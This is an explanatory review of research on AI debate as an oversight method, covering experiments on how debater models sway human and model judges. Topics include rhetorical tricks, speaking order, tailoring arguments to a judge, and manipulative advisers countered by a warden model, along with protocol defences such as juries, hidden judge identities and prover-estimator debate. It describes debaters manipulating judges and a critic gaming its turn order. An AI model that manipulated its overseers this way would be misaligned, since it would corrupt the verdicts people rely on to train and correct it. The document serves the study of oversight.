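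Bob's job is to find whatever counts against the answer, and he is rewarded for doing it well. The AI's suggestions were a poor substitute for this. When the AI had answered a question wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. The researchers didn't test whether a debater would have done better.

They also note that they knew of no oversight method that had helped human judges more than showing them a leading AI's answer and its argument for it. The 2026 experiment on science and technology didn't make that comparison. Its participants were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, whereas the models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges averaged about 80% on such questions before reading one. Participants would have done better, on average, by asking one of those models. Debate is meant for cases where a model might have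 a reason to deceive, and just asking the model doesn't help in those cases. In this experiment, though, the debaters argued for false claims only because the researchers told them to.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges would do better than one. After the experiments, they sorted 216 participants into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028), and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy in any of their human experiments.

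Most of this improvement came from reading the debate, not from voting. In a pooled sample of individual judges, 61.3% were right after the debate, so a simple majority vote added about one percentage point. Weighting votes by confidence added nearly three more, or two panels out of 72. Confidence weighting was also two panels ahead of the simple majority vote before the debate.

Discussion didn't clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, 127 participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Another 105 people each joined a discussion with two models arguing for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

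Panels of models sometimes did worse after discussion. The researchers instructed each model to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a member who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for members of the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%. The panels' accuracy then fell from 49% to 44%, as members conformed to the majority whether or not it was right.

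Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels, whose seven members were drawn from a pool of five models. The members also had different invented ages and backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

If models replace people as judges, debate could even entrench a bias. When a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge was told to hold a false belief, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. When it was told to hold a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. In both cases, the judge seems to have found support for the belief it was given. But debate corrected some false beliefs in other models, most clearly in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a biased person, a model that keeps its assigned belief may also just be following instructions.

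### Debates in which one side uses tricks

Liu and colleagues tested whether people could resist manipulation that had nothing to do with their beliefs. Participants decided which of two suspects had committed a minor crime, such as stealing a necklace, after seeing a six-turn debate but not the original story. Both sides presented selected facts, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other. Neither was allowed to invent evidence. Language models wrote one plain debate for each of four stories and 64 versions in which one side used a rhetorical trick.

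The average shift towards the side using a trick was 8.6 percentage points. The estimated shift was 11.1 points for extra length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 75 people judged debates with each trick, and none of the four effects was significant on its own. The differences between them were well within what chance could produce, so there is little reason to think that extra length is the most dangerous trick.

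Average accuracy hardly changed, from 51% in the plain debates to 52% in the manipulated ones, because the true side used tricks as often as the false side. If only the false side had used them, a shift of 8.6 points would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. But even without tricks, judges did no better than chance, and people who can't tell which case is stronger are probably easy to sway with presentation.

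The average also hides a large difference between the two speakers:

| Debate | People who chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|
| No tricks | 70.8% |
| First speaker used a trick | 66.9% |
| Second speaker used a trick | 49.7% |

Tricks gained the second speaker 21 points compared with the plain debates, but didn't help the first speaker. Perhaps the first speaker was already so popular that tricks could add little. The second speaker also spoke last, so nobody could answer its final speech. Or the plain debates may be a poor baseline, since only 72 people judged them and the 70.8% figure could easily be off by ten points.

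### Noticing the tricks

Optimists hope that an opposing debater can protect the judge by pointing out the other debater's manipulation. Liu and colleagues found that only 30% of people who judged a manipulated debate could say which side had used a trick. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Spotting the trick may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already decided against a side may have been readier to call it biased.

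People who identified the manipulated side were also no more accurate (52%, against 51%). Some of them presumably held the tricks against a side that happened to be right. People weren't good at telling whether a debate contained a trick, either. They reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. A judge might therefore believe a false accusation of trickery as readily as a true one.

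Even people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to side with the debater using tricks (p = 0.048). In the debates about science and technology, however, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. A panel that weights votes by confidence could therefore do badly when debaters have learned to make people feel sure, even if it does well when they haven't.

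Paying attention to the right evidence seems more promising. In the necklace story, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong suspected a colonel because he could have hidden the necklace in his large pockets. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so this approach doesn't help in every case.

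### The advantage of speaking first

In the detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%. If the effect of speaking order is real, it is larger than that of any of the tricks.

The experiment can't establish this, because the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% in the easiest story to 29% in the hardest, so the true side may simply have spoken second in the harder stories. Liu and colleagues say they balanced the order so that its effect couldn't be confused with anything else, but four stories are too few for that. They would have needed to show each debate in both orders.

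However, Carro and colleagues report that in their 2025 debates, which a model judged, speaking second could be an advantage because the second debater could respond to the first. Speaking order can't explain their 2026 results, because they prepared each debate in both orders.

### How debate can help a judge who is still easy to sway

The encouraging and discouraging results come from different comparisons. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compared judges after a debate with the same judges before it, and with people who had heard a lone consultant. Liu et al. compared debates with and without tricks. A judge can be more accurate after a debate than before it, but still less accurate than if the liar had argued without tricks.

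The simple model of the judge's accuracy puts the effects on one scale. Debate raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.31 in the COVID-19 experiment and by 0.66 in the one on science and technology. The tricks shifted the log-odds of a verdict by 0.37 towards the side using them. If only the false side had used tricks that strong, the results would have been roughly as follows:

| Experiment | Before the debate | After the debate | After a debate with tricks by the false side (estimate) |
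|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Science and technology claims | 41% | 58% | 49% |

Tricks would cancel all of debate's benefit in one case and a little over half in the other. This estimate is rough because it applies an effect measured on detective stories to other subjects.

The experiment may overstate the danger for two reasons. First, the researchers used only manipulated debates that had already worked on a model judge. Second, they had the models rewrite only the speeches of the side using the trick. The opponent's speeches were unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent never objected to a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant. The experiment therefore shows what tricks do when the opponent ignores them, whereas optimists about debate are counting on the opponent to respond.

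But the tricks could also have been stronger. They followed written instructions, whereas a trained debater would keep whatever had worked on real judges. The debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. And nobody tailored the tricks to individual judges, so the 8.6 points don't measure how much more a debater could gain by knowing its judge.

The experiments on mistaken beliefs don't answer that question either. Carro and colleagues hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters, and everyone assigned to a debate read a text written in advance. In the COVID-19 debates, a judge's questions could have revealed her views to GPT-4o, but nobody told it about her or trained it to use such hints.

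### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a test of tailoring in debates on questions with known answers used models as judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in their study, based on descriptions that included each person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Tailoring by both sides did not reduce the accuracy of these simulated judges, who were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters had read the judge's description and 77.3% when neither had.

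This may be weak evidence about people, though, because GPT-4o stood in for the human judges. It gave the same verdict as the person it was playing in 66% of debates, and in 68% when it had no role to play, so describing the person didn't make it a better stand-in. The study also didn't test debates in which only the liar had information about the judge.

An experiment with human judges would need questions that have a right answer and on which people hold real beliefs. The debaters would write fresh replies to each other, and the researchers would vary who receives information about the judge: neither debater, only the dishonest one, only the honest one, or both. In some debates, the researchers would secretly supply a description of a different judge. If that description helped as much as an accurate one, the advantage would come from having any description at all rather than from knowing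 the actual judge.

As an invented example, suppose judges are right 73% of the time when neither debater knows them, 60% when only Alice does and 79% when only Bob does. In the simple model, knowing the judge is worth *d* = 0.59 to Alice and *h* = 0.33 to Bob. If Bob's gain simply subtracts from Alice's, judges should be right 68% of the time when both debaters know them. A higher figure would mean that a well-informed Bob can undo some of Alice's tailoring, as the optimists expect. A lower figure would mean that *t* had shrunk, perhaps because both debaters were using their words to please the judge instead of to present evidence.

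Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers would need roughly 350 verdicts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, fewer than the 448 debates in the COVID-19 study. Detecting a fall to 65% would take almost 1,400 per condition.

Even this would test only debaters that had been told about their judge. To measure the effect of training, researchers would also have to let debaters practise on one group of judges, then compare that group's accuracy with a new group's. If only the familiar judges became less accurate, the debaters would have learned those judges' quirks, whereas a decline in both groups would mean they had found weaknesses that people share.

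## Can the rules of debate keep the judge from being exploited?

The developer of a debate system decides who judges, what the debaters learn about her, how much help she gets, and how her verdict becomes a reward. Each decision can block some ways of exploiting her, but doing so usually costs money, reduces accuracy, or both.

### Hiding the judge from the debaters

The simplest precaution is to keep the debaters from learning who the judge is. The developer picks a judge at random for each debate, gives the debaters no name or profile, and removes from the training data everything that identifies judges. Alice then has no description of the judge to tailor her arguments to, and she can't link a verdict to earlier ones by the same person. The random choice also stops anyone from steering a question to the judge most likely to get it wrong.

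Frequently replacing judges adds some protection in case an identifier reaches the debaters. Even a quirk worth 20 percentage points to Alice takes about 190 of one judge's verdicts to detect reliably. If the judge retires after 20 debates, the chance of detecting it is only about 15%. In the strictest version, the developer draws the judge only after the debate ends, so the debaters can't react to her.

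Hiding information about the judge also hurts the honest debater, because he can't correct a misunderstanding that he doesn't know about, as happened in Irving and Askell's informal debate. The benefit is uncertain too, because it depends on how much a debater gains from knowing the judge. Hiding her achieves almost nothing if the gain is 0.43 points, as in the largest experiment on political persuasion, but matters a lot if it is anything like the 16 points that former clerks gain with their old justice. Deleting names seems sensible either way, because it takes little effort and an honest debater has little use for them.

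### France's ban on profiling judges

France has tried to limit what people can learn about individual court judges. A 2016 law required its courts to publish their decisions online, which would let companies compile statistics on every judge. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed a ban on reusing the identity of a judge or court clerk to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The ban became law in 2019 and carries a penalty of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

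Terlier and his co-signatories wanted to prevent rankings that would label one judge harsher than another or more likely to side with women. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions* describes the aim as limiting forum shopping, in which litigants pick the court they expect to favour them. According to *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by the blogger pommedeterresautee, an earlier official inquiry had also raised concerns about personalised campaigns.

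But French courts still publish judges' names by default. A judge can have hers removed only by showing that publishing it threatens someone's safety or privacy. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest judges' union, complains that anyone can still build statistical models from the names, and says the dangers it warned of in 2018, including forum shopping, have largely come true. The union is campaigning to have all names removed. Its examples concern harassment, such as a parent at a school gate who demanded that a judge justify an acquittal. It gives no example of a lawyer using such statistics to tailor an argument.

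The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) presents a working group's almost unanimous view that courts should remove judges' names from decisions before publishing them. The group warned that people can sometimes still be identified by combining the facts of a case with other data. It also proposed selling fuller versions of the decisions to legal publishers and technology companies under contract. The firms best equipped to profile judges might therefore still have the names, and only the ban on profiling would restrain them. In the United States, where judges' names are always public, companies freely offer analyses of individual judges.

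Deleting judges' names before training is a better option for an AI developer than instructing debaters to ignore them, because a debater could still learn from names it had been told to ignore.

### What the judge's own questions reveal

Removing names doesn't hide what a judge reveals in her questions, even if the hints are unreliable. Suppose again that statistics impress 40% of judges and famous doctors the rest, but that judges of the first kind ask for numbers in only 70% of debates, and the others in 20%. If a judge asks for numbers, the probability that statistics impress her rises from 40% to

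(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 70%.

After a single request, the probability that the judge is more persuaded by statistics is 70%. If Alice again wins 70% of debates with the right style and 40% with the wrong one, she would then win 61% by citing statistics and 49% by naming doctors. If the judge makes the same request in the next round, and the two requests are independent for each kind of judge, the probability rises to 89%.

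The developer could forbid judges from asking questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports preliminary tests with model judges in which questions made no significant difference. So far, then, forbidding questions seems to do little harm to accuracy. But these tests used programming problems, and stories about which judges had no opinions that could lead to misunderstandings. A judge who has confused the drug under debate with another one needs some way to reveal the mistake.

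A gentler remedy is to have a separate model rewrite the judge's questions before the debaters see them. AISI suggests using redactors and paraphrasers to hide sensitive material from people who audit AI systems. Here, a paraphraser could turn "I don't trust percentages, so which doctors agree?" into "What other evidence is there?" Alice would learn less about the judge's tastes, but Bob would no longer know that the judge is about to dismiss his trial.

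### Juries

Several judges can hear the same debate and vote. Suppose there are three, each is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.275 + 0.444 ≈ 72%.

This improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. If Alice finds a weakness that all three share, they all make the same mistake, and the majority is no better than one judge. A jury can even do worse than a single judge. If a trick leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, and their errors are independent, a larger jury is wrong more often because the majority is more likely to choose the answer that each judge leans towards.

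| Judges | One judge right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 11 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time, independent errors | 65% | 72% | 85% |
| Right 65% of the time, identical errors | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Real juries probably fall between the first two rows. Carro and colleagues' panels of three were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, compared with about 67% if the judges' errors had been independent. With only 72 panels, the difference could be due to chance.

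Juries work better against individual tailoring. Suppose Alice knows one of three judges and writes for that judge, whose accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, while the other two are unaffected. Sitting alone, the judge Alice knows would be right half the time. The jury is right whenever both of the others are, and half the time when they disagree:

0.65² + 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 65%.

The jury therefore loses seven points to tailoring instead of fifteen. Even if Alice knows all three jurors, she has to appeal to all of them in one 100-word speech, which is hard unless they like the same things. So a developer should choose jurors with different backgrounds.

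Three judges cost three times as much as one. For training, the developer might do as well to buy three times as many debates with one judge each, since training averages out independent errors. Juries are more useful when people will act on one particular verdict, or when the debaters know something about the judges.

### Getting the judge to check

Other remedies are meant to make each judge more reliable. The legal scholars Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the judge Andrew Wistrich, who have studied how court judges rely on intuition, recommend aids such as checklists to make judges deliberate more. A checklist for the drug debate might include the question "Did anyone compare patients on the drug with similar patients who didn't take it?" That question would lead the judge to Bob's trial, even if she dislikes percentages.

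A fixed checklist also gives trained debaters something to optimize for. Alice could cite a trial that compared patients' cholesterol levels, and a hurried judge would tick the box. Good advice about what to check doesn't always help either. Freelancers who received an AI's suggestions for researching its answers were no more accurate than those who didn't.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers evidence that actual checking matters, at least for model judges. One copy of a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer without a critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

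The critic helped three of the five judges, reducing the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had checked something for itself.

| Judge | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
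| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

The last two judges mostly summarised the critic's argument. But their critics were also hardly better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so we can't tell from the experiment which problem mattered more.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number *s*. The solution checked only that *s* was at least *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved the solution. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through the problem again, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least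 5, and rejected the solution.

In the other problem, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, but the program contained no such rule. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection, which shows that a judge can appear to check a program without actually doing so.

Telling a judge to be suspicious doesn't necessarily make it check claims. The researchers' first instructions to Qwen3.5-35B encouraged scepticism, and the judge rejected many more right answers without accepting many fewer wrong ones. A developer could instead ask a human judge to name the claim that decided her verdict and write down how she checked it. In the drug debate, she could look up whether the cardiologist had ever studied this drug. She couldn't rerun the trial, though, and would still have to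 decide whom to trust about claims she can't check herself.

### A model that warns the judge

A third model can watch for manipulation on the judge's behalf. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) call such a model a warden in *LLM Wardens*. It reads the conversation and can send the person private advice after each message, but it can't block anything. They tested it on 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four decisions, the adviser secretly pushed for a worse choice.

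The manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. It helped least in the hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. The warden sometimes raised false alarms, such as treating sound advice to maximise expected returns in the investment task as possible manipulation.

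Whether these false alarms are worth it depends on how common manipulation is. If *m* is the share of advisers who manipulate, and a mistake costs the same whoever gave the advice, the warden does more good than harm when

35.0*m* > 8.6(1 − *m*),

which means that *m* must be above about 20%. When experimenters assign the answers in a debate, one side is always defending a false one, so this condition looks easy to meet. But Bob is already warning the judge about Alice, so a warden would probably add less in a debate than it did here.

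Each person talked to two manipulative advisers, only one of which had been given their personality scores and their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. The informed adviser's success rate was 19 points lower than the other's in the hiring decision, 20 points higher in a choice of business strategy, and about the same in the other two decisions. None of these differences was significant, and Wachowiak and colleagues say the study may have been too small to detect an effect. They also found no effect in 9,408 simulated conversations, with or without a warden, but in those, models played the people too. Personality scores may also be the wrong information to give an adviser, since they are little help in predicting which argument for a fund someone will believe.

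In the simulations, even wardens no stronger than the model they were protecting cut manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%, and the strongest wardens cut it to 10.8%. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical worked better than some wardens and worse than others.

A warden has an advantage over Bob because it gains nothing from either verdict, whereas Bob benefits from accusing Alice of manipulation whether or not she is guilty. A warden could help people like those in the detective debates, who reported bias almost as often when there were no tricks as when there were. However, if the debaters train while a warden is advising their judge, training will reward whatever manipulation the warden misses, much as Williams and colleagues' filters sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The developer could use the warden only after training, but then it would not protect the verdicts used to train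 the debaters.

### Fewer words and fixed meanings

Developers can also set equal word limits for the debaters. This keeps a debater from winning by writing more, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it had no limit. But tight limits also make it more valuable to know which arguments a particular judge will like, so it becomes more important to keep information about the judge from the debaters.

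Shortening the debate to a single exchange would give debaters less opportunity to adapt to the judge's comments. It would also stop a critic from saving its attack for a final turn that nobody can answer, as the critic trained by Wells and colleagues learned to do. For the three pairs of models that benefited from a critic, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. But their debaters had not trained against each other. In training, a debater may be more careful about what it says if it expects its opponent to answer.

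Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed, targets ambiguous language by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. If Alice says that the drug "works" and later changes what she means by it, Bob can ask the earlier copy for its definition. The copy doesn't know which definition will later suit Alice's argument. AISI points out that later experiments with human debaters have not used the method, which they could not fully reproduce because a person's mind can't be copied. The method is straightforward with AI debaters, and it might expose some tailoring, since a copy of Alice saved before the judge's first comment can't have adapted to that comment.

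### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

The protocol in Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is meant to make the judge's blind spots harmless. It assumes that she is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. The debate breaks the statement down into smaller questions for the judge.

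1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will overrule the judge. If *R*(*x*) = 1 means that question *x* is in the set, the set must satisfy Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε for questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. When the debate reaches a question in Bob's set, he replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes, true or false.
4. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds with Bob's answers in place.

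Suppose Alice's argument for the drug depends on the judge's mistaken belief that a famous doctor's opinion outweighs a large trial. If the judge is wrong on no more than a share ε of questions, Bob can choose those questions and supply the right answers, and Alice's argument fails. But a dishonest Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so a true statement needs enough independent support to hold up anyway. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands errors on any share ε of the questions.

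Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question but before the debate. The developer asks Cliff about each smaller question that comes up to find out whether Bob may overrule the judge on it. Cliff is reset each time so that its answers can't depend on earlier ones. To enforce the limit, the developer also tries Cliff on random questions from μ. For example, if Cliff overruled the judge on none of 300 such questions, the developer could be 95% confident that it would overrule the judge on less than 1% of questions from μ.

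The choice of μ is a serious gap, because a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't protect the judge from debaters who seek out her blind spots. The developer could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters raise, which are easy to record. But a debater looking for weaknesses would raise the questions the judge most often gets wrong, so a small ε would be much harder to justify.

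In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raises another difficulty, using an example from the theory of computation. Any one topic makes up only a tiny part of all questions, so Bob may be able to overrule the judge on that whole topic. Suppose one ordinary question in 10,000 is about heart drugs, and ε is 1%. Bob could replace every answer about heart drugs and use only a hundredth of his allowance, and an honest Alice would lose no matter how good her evidence was. Measuring errors on a narrower set of questions would help, but the developer would then have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong about heart drugs.

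Dai also asks how to set ε when many of the questions have no answer key. Irving replies that a developer can sometimes get better answers by giving teams of experts more time, then check the judge's answers against theirs. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this isn't a great solution, because it sets ε by what the system can tolerate instead of by how often the judge is wrong.

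The debaters' limited computing power causes further problems. Bob may not be able to find or describe the set that contains the judge's errors. Cliff must also anticipate questions that come up much later in the debate. Irving considered letting the set grow as the debate goes on, but the same question can come up in different branches of an argument, and he did not know how to divide the allowance among those branches.

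The protocol assumes that a judge's answer depends only on the question, apart from random variation. Tailored persuasion makes this assumption less plausible. In another comment, Roger Dearnaley points out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, stressed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. If Alice's wording counts as part of the question, she can look for wordings that mislead this particular judge, and those may be extremely rare in the distribution μ even if Alice uses them often.

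### What prover-estimator debate fixes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses long arguments that contain a flaw neither debater can find. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to identify the false one. Alice then picks a part and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until the judge can settle the last one herself.

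Consider again Alice's hundred technical claims about the heart, exactly one of which is false. Bob estimates that each claim has a 99% chance of being true and that exactly one of them is false, so he still rejects her conclusion. If Alice bets that 99% is too low for some claim, she gains 0.01 if the claim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Unless she knows where the flaw is, her expected gain is

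0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Betting that the estimate is too high gains her nothing on average either. So Bob doesn't need to find the flaw, and the paper proves he can produce good enough estimates with limited extra computation.

This protection puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage, because some sound arguments look just like obfuscated ones. To be sure of winning, she needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. In the paper, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρδ chance of changing when each part has at most a δ chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of another drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being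 wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion false every time.

This definition of stability dates from July 2026, when the researchers corrected an error in their main theorem. Stability also affects how many debates the developer needs to get a useful training signal, which is on the order of ρ*ᵈ* for *d* rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 100. AISI's research agenda lists a test with human participants as work still to be done.

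None of this corrects the judge's biases, because her answer in the last round counts as the truth. Suppose the final question is whether 6% of the patients on the drug had a second heart attack. Bob knows the trial's figures and says this is 95% likely. Alice bets that his estimate is too high, and the judge, who distrusts percentages, rejects the claim. Alice gains 0.95 and Bob loses 0.95. If he had said 5%, he would have lost only 0.05, so his training rewards him for predicting the judge's mistakes.

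Bob can't always protect himself that way. The judge might accept the statement that the drug made no difference but reject the figures that show it. Bob must then either disagree with one of the judge's answers or give estimates that contradict each other. Alice can bet against him either way.

Irving separates two requirements for such methods. First, if there were time to ask the judge every question in the argument, the result would have to be safe even with small errors. Second, debate training would have to reach one of those safe results without asking every question. Systematic bias can cause the first requirement to fail, however well the training works. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements for their safety case.
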